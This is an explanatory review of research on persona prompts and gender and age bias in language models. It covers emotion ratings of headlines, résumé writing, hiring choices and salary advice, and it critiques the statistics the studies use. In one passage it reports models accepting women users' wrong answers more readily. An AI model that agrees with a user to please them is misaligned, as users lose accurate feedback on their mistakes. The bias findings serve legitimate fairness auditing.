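The researchers also looked for an explanation in the models' neurons, small units that become more or less active as a model processes text. For each answer, they listed the ten most active neurons in every layer and calculated the share that were not on the baseline prompt's list. If new neurons meant that the model was using knowledge about the group, a higher share should go with better agreement. It did on toxicity for Llama and Qwen, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.77, but the correlation for Gemma on emotion was −0.98. The DeepSeek model had the highest shares, between 68% and 80%, but rarely benefited from a persona. Because the baseline asked a different question, some neurons would probably have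 been new with any persona.

### Do one to three attributes work best?

Kamruzzaman and colleagues report that agreement "consistently peaks" with one to three attributes and falls when the prompt includes all of them. The pattern is less clear in their table, which counts, for each task, how many of the five models did best with each number of attributes.

| Task and attributes available | None | One to three | Four or more |
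| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity, 8 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Sentiment, 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Politeness, 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Offensiveness, 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Emotion, 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 11 | 2 |

The prompt with no persona won most often. One of the eleven wins for small sets is also doubtful. Mistral's best offensiveness prompt scored 0.246, just above a baseline of 0.243, but another table in the paper lists that baseline as 0.284.

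Comparing the best small set of attributes with the full set is unfair because there are many small sets and only one full set. Eight attributes give 92 combinations of one to three, and the best of 92 scores will usually beat a single score even if the number of attributes makes no difference. Kamruzzaman and colleagues tested whether each combination differed significantly from the baseline, but they report no correction for the number of combinations. They also did not choose the best combination on one part of the data and test it on another, which would have removed the advantage.

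The paper's tables allow a fairer comparison between the full set of attributes and the average of the single-attribute prompts. The full set scored higher in 14 of the 25 combinations of model and task, lower in 10 and the same in one. It did worse for all five models on sentiment but better for all five on toxicity.

The full set of attributes sometimes helps, even by the paper's own significance tests, contrary to its statement that the full set never does. All eight attributes together raised Qwen's kappa on toxicity from 0.157 to 0.240, and all five raised Gemma's on politeness from 0.372 to 0.393. On emotion, the full set gave Mistral an accuracy of 60.1%, higher than any combination of two to six attributes, although age alone and gender alone did slightly better.

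Chance can't explain all of these results, however, and some small sets of attributes probably do suit these models on the toxicity task. All four winning personas on that task had three attributes or fewer, although winners from the 162 combinations of four to seven attributes would be expected more often by chance. The gains for Qwen (0.137) and Mistral (0.047) were also well above the roughly 0.02 needed for a single comparison to be significant.

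For politeness and offensiveness, by contrast, 25 of the 31 possible combinations have one to three attributes, so the best-performing persona was likely to have that few by chance alone.

Even on toxicity, the results are little help to someone writing a prompt. The best set of attributes differed for each model, and finding it required human ratings. None of the four models' best sets included gender, and only one included age.

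### Single and combined personas in larger models

*Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues, 2026) used both single-trait and combined personas with three larger models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Mistral Medium 3 and Qwen3. It used the two kinds of persona on different tasks, so it can't show whether adding traits helps.

Models given single-trait personas sorted 500 social media posts into hate speech, offensive language and normal posts. The prompt encouraged exaggeration with the line "Imagine you have lived your whole life shaped by this trait." Even so, the male and female personas gave most posts the same label, disagreeing on 15% in GPT-OSS, 17% in Mistral and 28% in Qwen3. The personas aged 15, 35 and 65 disagreed on 18% of posts in GPT-OSS, 18% in Mistral and 46% in Qwen3. These rates are higher partly because three personas have more chances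 to disagree than two.

Some of this disagreement is probably random. Qwen3 used the three labels in similar overall proportions for the male and female personas, with no significant difference. Changes in one direction must therefore have largely canceled changes in the other, as random variation would produce. A model's label could also change between runs with the same persona and post, as when GPT-OSS chose "offensive language" on one run and "hate speech" on another.

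Whether a persona improved the labels depended more on the model than on the person described. Of the 21 single-trait personas, 11 significantly improved Mistral's labels, while 16 made Qwen3's worse. The personas that did best overall also tended to do best on posts about gender, race or religion, whichever group the persona represented. With these personas, the models flagged fewer harmless posts, so the personas probably helped by making the models less strict in general.

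Each combined persona specified an age (25 or 45), a gender and an ethnicity, as in "a 25-year-old Caucasian male". The tasks were to answer common-sense questions and to judge whether sentences from movie reviews were positive or negative. Answers were more alike across these personas (alphas of 0.84 to 0.98) than across the single-trait gender and age personas on the social media posts (0.61 to 0.87). The difference in tasks could explain this, since people also disagree less about a movie review than about hate speech.

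For these two tasks, Yang and colleagues had answers from six groups of real people, defined by age and ethnicity but not gender. For each group, model and task, they list the persona whose answers matched the group best, which gives 36 results. The best persona shared the group's age and ethnicity in only 4 of them, compared with about 6 expected by chance. It had the right age in 18, the number expected by chance. The twelve personas scored close together, so small differences decided which came first. Still, if the models had used age correctly, a 45-year-old persona should have matched the older groups best more often than that.

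## Emotional reactions assigned to men and women aged 25 and 60

Models can also predict how a persona would feel about an event or a news story, such as whether a headline would frighten a 60-year-old woman. Stereotypes about emotion are old and familiar, so a model can learn many of them from its training text.

### Anger for men and sadness for women

In *Angry Men, Sad Women*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) had five models name the main emotion a man or a woman would feel in 7,586 real situations. The situations come from ISEAR, a survey published in 1994 in which about 3,000 people in 37 countries described events that had made them feel anger, disgust, fear, guilt, joy, sadness or shame. The models were GPT-4, a small Mistral model and three sizes of Llama 2. Newer models have since replaced all five. Each model answered as a man and as a woman, with three wordings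 of the persona instruction. The researchers kept the 212,936 one-word replies.

| Emotion | Male persona | Female persona |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anger | 13,173 | 7,042 |
| Frustration | 9,419 | 5,990 |
| Pride | 3,275 | 1,392 |
| Sadness | 6,886 | 10,635 |
| Fear | 10,604 | 12,589 |
| Joy | 4,415 | 6,520 |

The events were the same for the male and female personas, so the events can't explain the differences. The largest Llama 2 model answered "anger" 3,270 times with a male persona and 645 times with a female one. Mistral had the smallest gender differences, followed by GPT-4, which still answered "pride" about twice as often for men and "hurt" twice as often for women.

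One of the events was "When I had a serious argument with a dear person". The smallest Llama 2 model answered "anger" when responding as a man and "sadness" when responding as a woman. The person who had described the argument was a woman, and she had felt angry.

To check this more widely, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues limited the middle-sized Llama 2 model to the survey's seven emotions and compared its answers with what people had reported. With the male persona, the model identified 93% of the events that had caused anger, but only 51% of its "anger" answers were correct. With the female persona, it identified 49% of those events, and 81% of its "anger" answers were correct. Dividing the first percentage by the second in each case shows that, compared with the people surveyed, the model answered "anger" 1.8 times as often with the male persona and 0.6 times as often with the female persona.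 For sadness, the ratio was 1.0 with the male persona and 2.1 with the female persona.

This is good evidence of a stereotype in that model, although the prompts encouraged it. One version of the prompt asked for answers "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity", which invites generalizations about what women are like. The models also had to pick a single emotion, so a slight tendency toward sadness could remove anger from the answer.

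Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, found a weaker pattern when they gave 300 of the same events to four newer models. They applied the descriptors to the user who described the event, not to the rater. The expected gender pattern, with more negative emotions such as anger for men and more positive ones for women, appeared in only four of eight settings.

In Llama 3, the gender difference in anger reversed when prompts could also give an age and a culture. With gender alone, "female" raised the predicted intensity of anger by 0.007 and "male" lowered it by 0.005. In the other prompts, "female" lowered it by 0.006 and "male" raised it by 0.003. Llama 3 also predicted stronger emotions for users under 18 than for older ones. These shifts are tiny, and the four models' predictions matched the emotion people had reported only 12% to 18% of the time.

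### Six feelings about 600 headlines

*Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki, 2026) used news instead of private events, with 300 false and 300 true headlines from the American fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact. The 12 personas combined two genders, three races (Asian, Black and white) and two ages (25 and 60). The models were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, all small and cheap to run.

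A shortened and slightly reworded prompt:

```
Read the headline. You are aware that it is confirmed FALSE.
Now pretend you are a 60-year-old White female.
Pick one word on each scale that fits your reaction.
Fear: neutral / fearless / fearful
Mood: neutral / happy / unhappy
Anger: neutral / calm / angry
Mental state: neutral / mentally sharp / mentally exhausted
Control: neutral / being protected / being controlled
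Confidence: neutral / confident / confused
```

Each model saw every headline twice, in separate conversations, once without a label and once with a label correctly stating whether it was true or false. In a related experiment without personas, labeling false headlines as false raised the share of positive ratings from 15% to 68%, while labeling true headlines as true had little effect.

The researchers ran every prompt six times, once for each possible order of the three options, and kept a rating only if at least four runs agreed. This rule removes many answers that depend on the order of the options, a problem Ahnert and colleagues found in political surveys. It also discards the headlines for which a model's ratings are least stable, where a persona might have the most influence. Without a persona, Nemotron gave a stable confidence rating for 751 of 1,000 false headlines, but for only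 369 when the same headlines carried the label.

The study has no proper baseline because the prompt without a persona included an instruction to imagine having emotions, and the persona prompts did not. The results therefore show how the personas' ratings differ from each other, but not how much each persona changed the model's default ratings.

### How to read an odds ratio

AlDahoul and colleagues report the differences as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. If p is the share of ratings above a given point on the scale, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the odds ratio compares two groups:

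OR = [p(women) / (1 − p(women))] / [p(men) / (1 − p(men))]

Suppose a model rates 100 headlines. With a male persona, it answers "angry" 40 times, "neutral" 40 times and "calm" 20 times, so the odds of a rating better than "angry" are 60/40 = 1.5. With a female persona, it answers "angry" 50 times, "neutral" 36 times and "calm" 14 times, so the odds are 50/50 = 1. The odds ratio is 1/1.5 = 0.67. Comparing "calm" with the other two answers gives nearly the same ratio, (14/86) / (20/80) = 0.65. The researchers' regression assumes that the two ratios are equal and estimates a single figure, averaged over the persona's other traits. A ratio below 1 means that the model assigns more negative feelings to women than to men, and a ratio above 1 means that it assigns them more positive ones.

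An odds ratio doesn't show how many ratings changed. In the example, ten more headlines made the woman angry than the man. The odds ratio would also be 0.66 if the man were calm about 98 headlines and the woman about 97, a difference of one headline, because the odds would be 49 and 32.3. This matters most for headlines labeled false, where many ratings are close to the positive end of the scale.

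### Women compared with men

The table gives the odds ratios for female personas compared with male ones. Parentheses mark differences that are not statistically significant, and a dash marks an estimate that the researchers considered unreliable.

| Model | Headlines | Mood | Anger | Fear | Confidence | Control | Mental state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT | False, no label | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
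| GPT | Labeled false | 0.56 | (0.86) | (1.02) | 0.41 | 3.41 | 0.50 |
| GPT | True, no label | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.51 | (1.02) | 0.59 |
| GPT | Labeled true | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.68 | (0.97) | 0.73 |
| Llama | False, no label | 0.89 | (0.93) | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Llama | Labeled false | (1.02) | 0.67 | 1.32 | 0.81 | (1.04) | 0.52 |
| Llama | True, no label | (1.04) | (1.06) | 0.76 | 0.86 | (1.03) | 0.65 |
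| Llama | Labeled true | (0.97) | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.87 | (0.97) | 0.66 |
| Claude | False, no label | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Claude | Labeled false | 2.09 | – | – | – | 2.30 | – |
| Claude | True, no label | (0.95) | (1.01) | 0.79 | (0.95) | (0.95) | 0.87 |
| Claude | Labeled true | (1.00) | (0.97) | 0.77 | (0.98) | (0.96) | (0.96) |
| Nemotron | False, no label | (0.94) | 1.08 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
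| Nemotron | Labeled false | 1.73 | 1.26 | 0.57 | 0.77 | (0.95) | 0.67 |
| Nemotron | True, no label | (1.00) | 1.15 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Nemotron | Labeled true | (1.05) | 1.30 | 0.93 | 1.14 | 1.09 | (1.02) |

Female personas got significantly more negative feelings in 55 of the 92 usable comparisons and significantly more positive ones in 11. Chance alone would produce about five significant results in 92 comparisons. Of the 66 found, 64 remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

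The models mostly described women as more fearful, confused and mentally exhausted than men, rating them more negatively in 38 of 45 comparisons on those three scales. On mood, anger and control, women got more negative ratings in 17 comparisons and more positive ones in 9, with no significant difference in the other 21.

GPT showed the most consistent gender gap, assigning women more negative reactions than men in 19 of 24 comparisons. Its one exception was an odds ratio of 3.41 for control, which may involve few ratings. Without a persona, GPT rated 98% of the headlines labeled false as neutral on that scale. If male personas felt protected in 2% of cases, this odds ratio would mean that female personas did in only 6.5%. Llama's only exception was that it rated women as less fearful than men about headlines labeled false. Claude assigned women more negative reactions on all six scales for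 false headlines without a label, but it showed little gender difference for true ones.

Nemotron's ratings come closest to the pattern from 2024. It rated women as calmer and more fearful than men in all four conditions. The other three models never rated women as significantly less angry than men, and sometimes rated them as angrier.

The change of format may explain part of this difference from the older study. When a model must name one emotion, it can't assign a woman both sadness and anger. With a separate scale for each feeling, it can rate the same woman as both angrier and more frightened. The models and the kind of event also changed, so we can't conclude that the stereotype of the angry man has faded.

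### Sixty-year-olds compared with 25-year-olds

The age results, in the same format, depend far more on the model.

| Model | Headlines | Mood | Anger | Fear | Confidence | Control | Mental state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT | False, no label | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.91 | (0.95) | 0.79 | (1.01) |
| GPT | Labeled false | 0.35 | (1.05) | (1.07) | 0.66 | 1.70 | (0.94) |
| GPT | True, no label | 0.85 | (1.04) | (1.06) | 1.11 | (0.95) | 1.33 |
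| GPT | Labeled true | (0.99) | 1.42 | 1.30 | 1.33 | 1.15 | 1.27 |
| Llama | False, no label | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Llama | Labeled false | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 1.60 | 0.43 |
| Llama | True, no label | 0.87 | 0.85 | (0.91) | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Llama | Labeled true | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Claude | False, no label | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.78 | (0.92) | 0.77 | (0.99) |
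| Claude | Labeled false | 2.29 | – | – | – | 4.07 | – |
| Claude | True, no label | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 | (1.05) | 0.86 | 1.36 |
| Claude | Labeled true | (0.94) | (0.97) | 0.83 | (0.99) | (0.94) | (0.99) |
| Nemotron | False, no label | (0.91) | 0.87 | (1.05) | (1.10) | (1.02) | (0.97) |
| Nemotron | Labeled false | 0.44 | 0.86 | 1.12 | (1.07) | 1.42 | 0.87 |
| Nemotron | True, no label | 0.94 | (1.00) | 1.10 | (1.05) | (1.05) | (1.00) |
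| Nemotron | Labeled true | 1.10 | 1.18 | 1.20 | 1.29 | 1.18 | 1.19 |

Llama rated 60-year-olds more negatively than 25-year-olds in 22 of 24 comparisons. GPT's significant results were almost evenly split, with seven negative and eight positive. Nemotron had five negative and nine positive.

The models differ most clearly on headlines labeled true. Compared with 25-year-olds, Nemotron rated 60-year-olds more positively on all six scales and GPT did so on five, while Llama rated them more negatively on all six. Claude rated them as more fearful, with no other significant difference.

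All four models agreed in only three of the 24 combinations of scale and headline condition. In those three, they rated older personas as angrier about unlabeled false headlines, less happy about unlabeled true headlines, and better protected once they knew a headline was false.

The study tested only one wording of each persona and had no placebo persona. The researchers resampled the headlines, which shows that an effect would probably hold for other headlines of the same kind, but not that "aged 62" or "retired" would have the same effect as "60-year-old". Placebo personas that differed only in their house number, 25 or 60, would have shown how much of the difference comes from changing a number in the prompt.

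### How opposite effects cancel out

For headlines labeled true, 18 of the 24 age odds ratios in the table are statistically significant, 11 in favor of the older personas and 7 against them. The median of all 24 is 0.99, so the median alone would suggest that age made no difference.

Averaging even two models can hide their age differences. On confidence, GPT's odds ratio for headlines labeled true is 1.33 and Llama's is 0.78. Odds ratios multiply, so the suitable average is the square root of 1.33 × 0.78, which is 1.02, or almost no age difference. But a company that uses either model gets a clear age difference, and its direction depends on the model.

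By contrast, the models assigned more negative feelings to Black personas than to white ones in 82 of 84 significant comparisons, so averaging over the models hides little of that gap.

Averages over feelings or conditions can also mislead. When GPT was told that a headline was false, it rated older personas as much less happy (odds ratio 0.35) but better protected (1.70). Each odds ratio is also an average over headlines, so opposite effects on different headlines can cancel out.

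### What can be concluded without human ratings

AlDahoul and colleagues found that the stated gender and age affect a model's emotion ratings. They did not ask people to react to the headlines, so their results don't show whether real readers differ in the same way. They propose equal ratings as a goal for deployed systems, not as a description of people. That goal makes sense for a news assistant with a persona, since a warning shouldn't sound more alarming because the persona is a woman, but less so for simulating readers, whose reactions may differ by gender and age.

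Research on people does not settle whether the extra fear in female personas reflects a real difference between women and men, exaggerates one or is unfounded. *There Is No News Like Bad News* found that women remembered real negative news better than men did. Reading the news did not raise women's stress hormone levels, but it made them react more strongly to a stressful test afterwards. *Gender Differences in Emotional Response* notes that decades of research have produced no consensus on whether women are more emotional than men, and that what people feel can differ from what they express.

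GPT and Nemotron assigned calmer reactions to 60-year-olds than to 25-year-olds for headlines labeled true, while Llama did the opposite for the same headlines. These patterns can't both match real readers, so even without human ratings, we know that at least one of these models would misrepresent older people in a simulated survey.

For a proper test, researchers could ask people to rate their own reactions to the 600 headlines and break the ratings down by gender and age. In *Emotions in misinformation studies*, people rated their own reactions to false and real news, and their anger was 0.67 points higher for false items on a six-point scale.

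The ratings would have to come from the people who have the feelings, because observers' errors also depend on gender. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) used more than a million social media posts that the writers had tagged with their own mood. Automatic classifiers, including language models, misread men's posts more often than women's, even though the input didn't state the writer's gender. In a smaller dataset of described events, the majority answer from human annotators was wrong for 23.4% of men's descriptions and 18.2% of women's. If such annotators supplied the reference ratings, a model could match them well and still be wrong about men's emotions.

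### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

The figures in parentheses in the two tables are not significant, which means that their confidence intervals include 1. They are not by themselves evidence of equal treatment, because a wide interval includes many other values too. GPT's age effect on anger for headlines labeled false is 1.05, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.32, so the data are compatible with odds of a calmer rating that are anywhere from 16% lower to 32% higher for older personas. Claude's gender effect on mood for headlines labeled true is 1.00, with an interval from 0.95 to 1.04, which rules out all but a very small difference.

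To show equality, researchers need an equivalence test. They decide in advance how large a difference would matter, for example any odds ratio outside 0.90 to 1.11, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies inside those limits. With these limits, Claude's result would pass and GPT's would fail, although both count as "not significant". AlDahoul and colleagues make the same distinction but set no such limits, so their study can detect unequal treatment but can't show that a model treats women and men, or young and old, alike.

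The dashes in Claude's rows, by contrast, mean that the persona hardly ever changed Claude's ratings on those four scales once it had information that a headline was false. The ratings were nearly uniform, and only 3 to 9 of the 300 headlines got different ratings from different personas, which is too few to estimate an odds ratio.

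## Ratings of job applicants and salary advice by gender and age

In most experiments on hiring, the gender or age in the prompt describes the applicant or a user who wants career advice, rather than the rater the model plays. A lower score or salary for a woman can therefore be an allocative harm. The experiments are still relevant to persona prompts because the same words trigger the associations. A model that makes a woman younger and less experienced when it writes her résumé may do the same when it answers as her. This is an inference, though, because a word that affects the output in one position can have no effect in another.

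### Résumés written for women and men

In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Nature, 2025), Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan had ChatGPT write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations, from bookkeeper to astronaut. Of these, 34,560 were for named applicants, with 20 résumés requested for each combination of occupation and name. The researchers used 16 female and 16 male names, matched for popularity, ethnicity and associated age group, since an old-fashioned name would by itself suggest an older applicant. The prompt asked for a date of birth, a graduation date and the years of relevant experience, all of which the model had to invent.

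The model was GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap version of GPT-4o. The paper dates the work to June 2024, but OpenAI released GPT-4o mini that July, so either the month or the model's name must be wrong.

On average, the women in the résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 fewer years of experience. Compared with unnamed applicants, the women were younger and less experienced, and the men were older and more experienced. The men were still 1.3 years older when the model chose the applicant's name and gender itself, so the names alone don't explain the gap.

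People make the same assumption. In another part of the study, Americans who thought an occupation was mostly female estimated the average age of its workers to be 2.15 years lower than those who thought it was mostly male did.

### Checking the ages against the census

The stereotype that working women are younger than working men is easier to check than most, because age is simple to measure, while researchers disagree about how to measure a trait like assertiveness. Guilbeault and colleagues found no clear difference in age between women and men in the American workforce from 2009 onward. They also found that workers in occupations with a larger share of women were neither younger nor older than workers in other occupations.

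This makes the model's age gap look invented, but the check is indirect. The government statistics give age by gender for only five broad industries, such as sales and management, not for single occupations. The researchers compared these figures with the apparent ages of people in Google Images, not with the ages in ChatGPT's résumés. In the service and production industries, women were older than men in every year examined, while the images showed older men. Women in a single occupation, such as astronaut or harpist, could still be younger than the men. The comparison also covers only age, so it can't show whether the gap in experience is accurate.

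### Scores that depend on gender and age together

The same model then scored each résumé from 1 to 100 for its quality and its fit with the job. Older applicants scored higher, by about 0.04 points per year of age after adjustment for name and occupation. To test whether age helped men more than women, the researchers used a regression with an interaction, a term that lets the effect of one trait depend on another. Leaving out the adjustments, it has this form:

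score = a + b × age + c × male + d × (male × age)

Here "male" is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. The difference between a man and a woman of the same age is c + d × age, so it changes with age unless d is zero. The estimate of d was 0.04, so the difference shifts 1.6 points in men's favor between ages 25 and 65.

Young women scored higher than young men, but older men scored highest. For example, if a 25-year-old woman scored 0.6 points above a 25-year-old man, and a 65-year-old man scored 1.0 point above a 65-year-old woman, the average across both ages would put men ahead by only 0.2 points.

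In the study, older women scored higher than younger women but lower than men of the same age. Stanford University's news article about the study, *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women*, needs that qualification. In the article, Guilbeault criticizes AI companies for relying on filters that block obviously stereotypical material. Such filters can miss a bias that appears only when gender and age are combined.

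The effects are small. At 0.04 points per year, an age gap of 1.6 years corresponds to about 0.06 points out of 100. But the fitted scores all lay in the 90s, and when hundreds of applicants are nearly tied, a fraction of a point can decide who gets an interview.

It is also unclear whether the model penalized older women or was responding to differences in the résumés it had written. Older applicants would usually have had more experience, which is a legitimate reason for a higher score, and the model may also have given older men better careers than older women. The researchers could have told these explanations apart by swapping the names on finished résumés and scoring them again.

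### The same word in three positions

*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that varied gender but not age, with four models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Mixtral 8x22B. In the first, the models answered 1,800 multiple-choice questions after an ordinary persona prompt such as "You are a female". The personas made almost no difference to accuracy. Only 5 of 720 comparisons by gender, ethnicity or migrant status were significant, fewer than the 36 expected by chance at a 5% threshold. GPT-4o mini answered 88% of the biology questions correctly as a woman and 89% as a man.

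In the second experiment, users whose gender was stated gave an answer and asked whether it was correct. In every comparison with a significant gender difference, the model accepted the woman's answer more often, even when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that models may be more agreeable toward people whom stereotypes usually disadvantage. The experiment covered 18 subjects, four models, and both right and wrong answers, which makes 144 comparisons. About seven could be significant by chance, but chance would not make all of them favor women. Accepting a wrong answer also doesn't help a woman who wants to know whether she has made a mistake.

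In the third experiment, the researchers asked models what salary a user should request for a junior or senior job in Denver in each of five fields, and ran each prompt 30 times. Claude 3.5 Haiku suggested salaries between roughly $110,000 and $140,000 for a senior medical job, with lower ones for women. The gender difference was significant in four of the ten jobs for Claude, but in only one for GPT-4o mini.

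Sorokovikova and colleagues report that 27.8% of all comparisons between personas were significant, but only a tenth of these comparisons concerned gender. They also combined the traits with the highest average salaries into one persona and those with the lowest into another. The "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher figures than the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests. Since the two personas differ in three traits, this result doesn't show how much gender contributed.

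### Lower salaries and different priorities

In the first experiment in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) used 6,000 open-ended requests for negotiation advice from users who stated their gender and an age of 35 or 45. Men got higher salary recommendations than women in all six combinations of age and occupation, by an average of $2,408. If an employer agreed to pay a man and a woman their recommended salaries and gave each a 3% raise every year, the man would earn about $27,600 more over ten years.

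The second experiment sent 80,000 requests to four newer models and signaled gender through names and pronouns. All four recommended higher salaries for men, but the gap ranged from $1,594 for Llama 3.3 to $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average gap was $5,820, or about $2,450 without Claude. The experiment included no applicants of unstated gender, so it can't show whether the models lowered recommended salaries for women or raised them for men.

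The models also ranked 25 terms that a candidate might negotiate. They ranked remote work (odds ratio 2.32) and parental leave (2.26) higher for women, and stock options (0.61) and relocation assistance (0.63) higher for men. In the first experiment, 80% of mentions of childcare support appeared in advice to women, although the users had said nothing about having children.

To test whether this reflected a stereotype, Born and colleagues asked 500 Americans how strongly each term suggested a traditional breadwinner or a traditional caregiver. The more a term suggested a caregiver, the more the models favored it for women, with an absolute correlation of 0.71. This shows that the advice follows a traditional division of roles, but not how well it matches what women and men want. Even if more women than men want flexible hours, a woman who hasn't mentioned them may prefer to negotiate for stock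 options. The harm also depends on whether users follow the advice and whether employers agree to their requests, neither of which the experiments measured.

### More likely to get the job, but at lower pay

A model can be biased against women in pay without being biased against hiring them. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, told seven models to act as a hiring manager and gave them 120 real résumés under different names or pronouns. In separate conversations, the models rated how qualified the applicant was, decided whether to hire them and proposed a salary. The data come from a 2024 thesis, so the models are old. They include GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2.

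Women were 14% more likely than men to get the job, and most models rated them as more qualified. Yet all the models except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less money on average. The pay gap was under three cents on the dollar across all industries, but it reached 11 cents for Mistral in consulting.

Gerszberg and colleagues suspect that the models overcorrect when they detect a risk of appearing biased. That could explain the contrast if a hiring decision looks more like a test for discrimination than a salary question does, but the researchers did not test this. Whatever the cause, an audit that uses only one of the three questions may miss a bias or get its direction wrong.

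### Choosing between Mr. X and Ms. X

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, made models choose between a man and a woman directly. They used 332,044 advertisements from an Indian government job portal and six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A reworded version of the prompt:

```
Mr. X and Ms. X have equal skills and the same background.
Which of them would you interview for this job?
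Answer only "Mr. X" or "Ms. X".
Job advertisement: [text of the advertisement]
```

The researchers also reversed the order of the two applicants. The table shows how often each model chose the woman, leaving out refusals.

| Model | Man listed first | Woman listed first | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral | 1.4% | 99.9% | 50.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 17.3% | 19.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 41.0% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
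| Granite 3.1 | 61.3% | 79.6% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 | 73.2% | 99.5% | 86.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 87.3% | 99.2% | 93.3% |

Ministral chose whichever applicant came first, so it appeared to reject almost every woman in the original order. Averaged over both orders, three models favored women, two favored men and Ministral favored neither. This contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that most models tend to favor men.

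A forced choice can make a weak preference look strong, as with the one-word emotions. If a model gives "Ms. X" a probability of 45% for every advertisement and always writes the more likely answer, it will never choose a woman.

The pattern across jobs is better evidence of a stereotype, because a fixed preference for one gender or one place in the order would affect all jobs alike. Llama 3.1, whose choices hardly depended on the order, chose the woman for 31% of construction jobs and 50% of personal care jobs. It associated remote work and flexible schedules with women, and travel and night shifts with men, much like the salary advice from newer models. The jobs for which it chose women paid about 4% less, but this gap disappeared when the researchers compared similar jobs. About 2% of the advertisements openly requested a man or a woman, and Llama 3.1 followed nearly 90% of these requests.

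### Changing the recruiter's personality

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi also had Llama 3.1 choose in the persona of a recruiter who was high or low in one of five personality traits. Without an assigned personality, it had chosen the woman 41% of the time.

| Trait | Chose the woman, high in trait | Chose the woman, low in trait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | 95.4% | 26.4% |
| Agreeableness | 78.6% | 11.0% |
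| Extraversion | 43.8% | 61.5% |
| Emotional stability | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| Conscientiousness | 23.1% | 47.8% |

These figures leave out refusals, which rose from 6% with no assigned personality to 64% with low agreeableness. The low-agreeableness persona often objected that choosing by gender would be discriminatory. Recruiter personas low in conscientiousness or emotional stability refused about a quarter of the time, saying instead that they couldn't be bothered or felt too anxious.

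The effect of openness may be partly political, because the description of an open person included liberal views and that of a closed person included conservative ones. The prompt for low agreeableness listed immorality and selfishness, which may have triggered the model's safety training. Real recruiters who are merely blunt or competitive might behave differently.

The paper's conclusion that less agreeable personas reduce stereotyping holds for occupations but not for pay. To compare the personas fairly, the researchers adjusted the cutoff for each one so that it chose women for half of the jobs. They then calculated what share of the women would have to change occupation to match the men's distribution. This share was 14% for the disagreeable recruiter and about 25% for the model with no personality. But women's jobs paid roughly 36% less than men's with the disagreeable recruiter, compared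 with about 9% less with no personality.

In a further test, Llama 3.1 imitated 99 historical figures, and all but four of them raised the share of women it chose. Imitating women's rights advocates produced some of the highest shares, including 99% for Mary Wollstonecraft. Since almost every figure raised the share, part of the increase may come from adding any persona at all, as the placebo experiments on offensiveness would suggest.

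### German résumés without an obvious gender difference

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 60 Japanese résumés with male and female names. All five favored the women. Telling the models to be neutral made no meaningful difference, but removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect.

The remedy may not work if a model was given the applicant's name when it wrote the résumé. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) combined each of 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company with 40 names. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and models from the Qwen 3 family each wrote 1,200 résumés in German from these combinations. The women's and men's résumés were about equally long and showed no consistent difference in how often they used words from two established lists, one of assertive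 and competitive language and the other of cooperative and warm language.

The researchers then removed the names and replaced gendered job titles with neutral ones. A simple classifier, trained on some profiles and tested on others, could still tell whether the applicant had a male or a female name. It was right 83% of the time for GPT-4o mini, 88% for Gemini and 67% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 50% for guessing.

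The most important clue was the word *Fachkraft*, a neutral term for a skilled worker or specialist, which the models tended to use for women. For men, GPT-4o mini tended to use *Fachmann*, which has the same meaning but contains the word for "man", and Gemini tended to use *Profi*. The researchers had merged *Fachmann* with its feminine form, *Fachfrau*, but *Fachkraft* remained a separate word.

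This difference may reflect German grammar more than a stereotype about women's abilities, since a model that doesn't call a woman a *Fachmann* has to use another word. Screening software trained on past decisions that favored men could still disadvantage women by marking down *Fachkraft*, even without seeing a name. Leininger and colleagues did not test whether any screening system does this. They did find a slightly more stereotypical pattern in the Qwen model, which associated sport and the word for "goal-oriented" with men.

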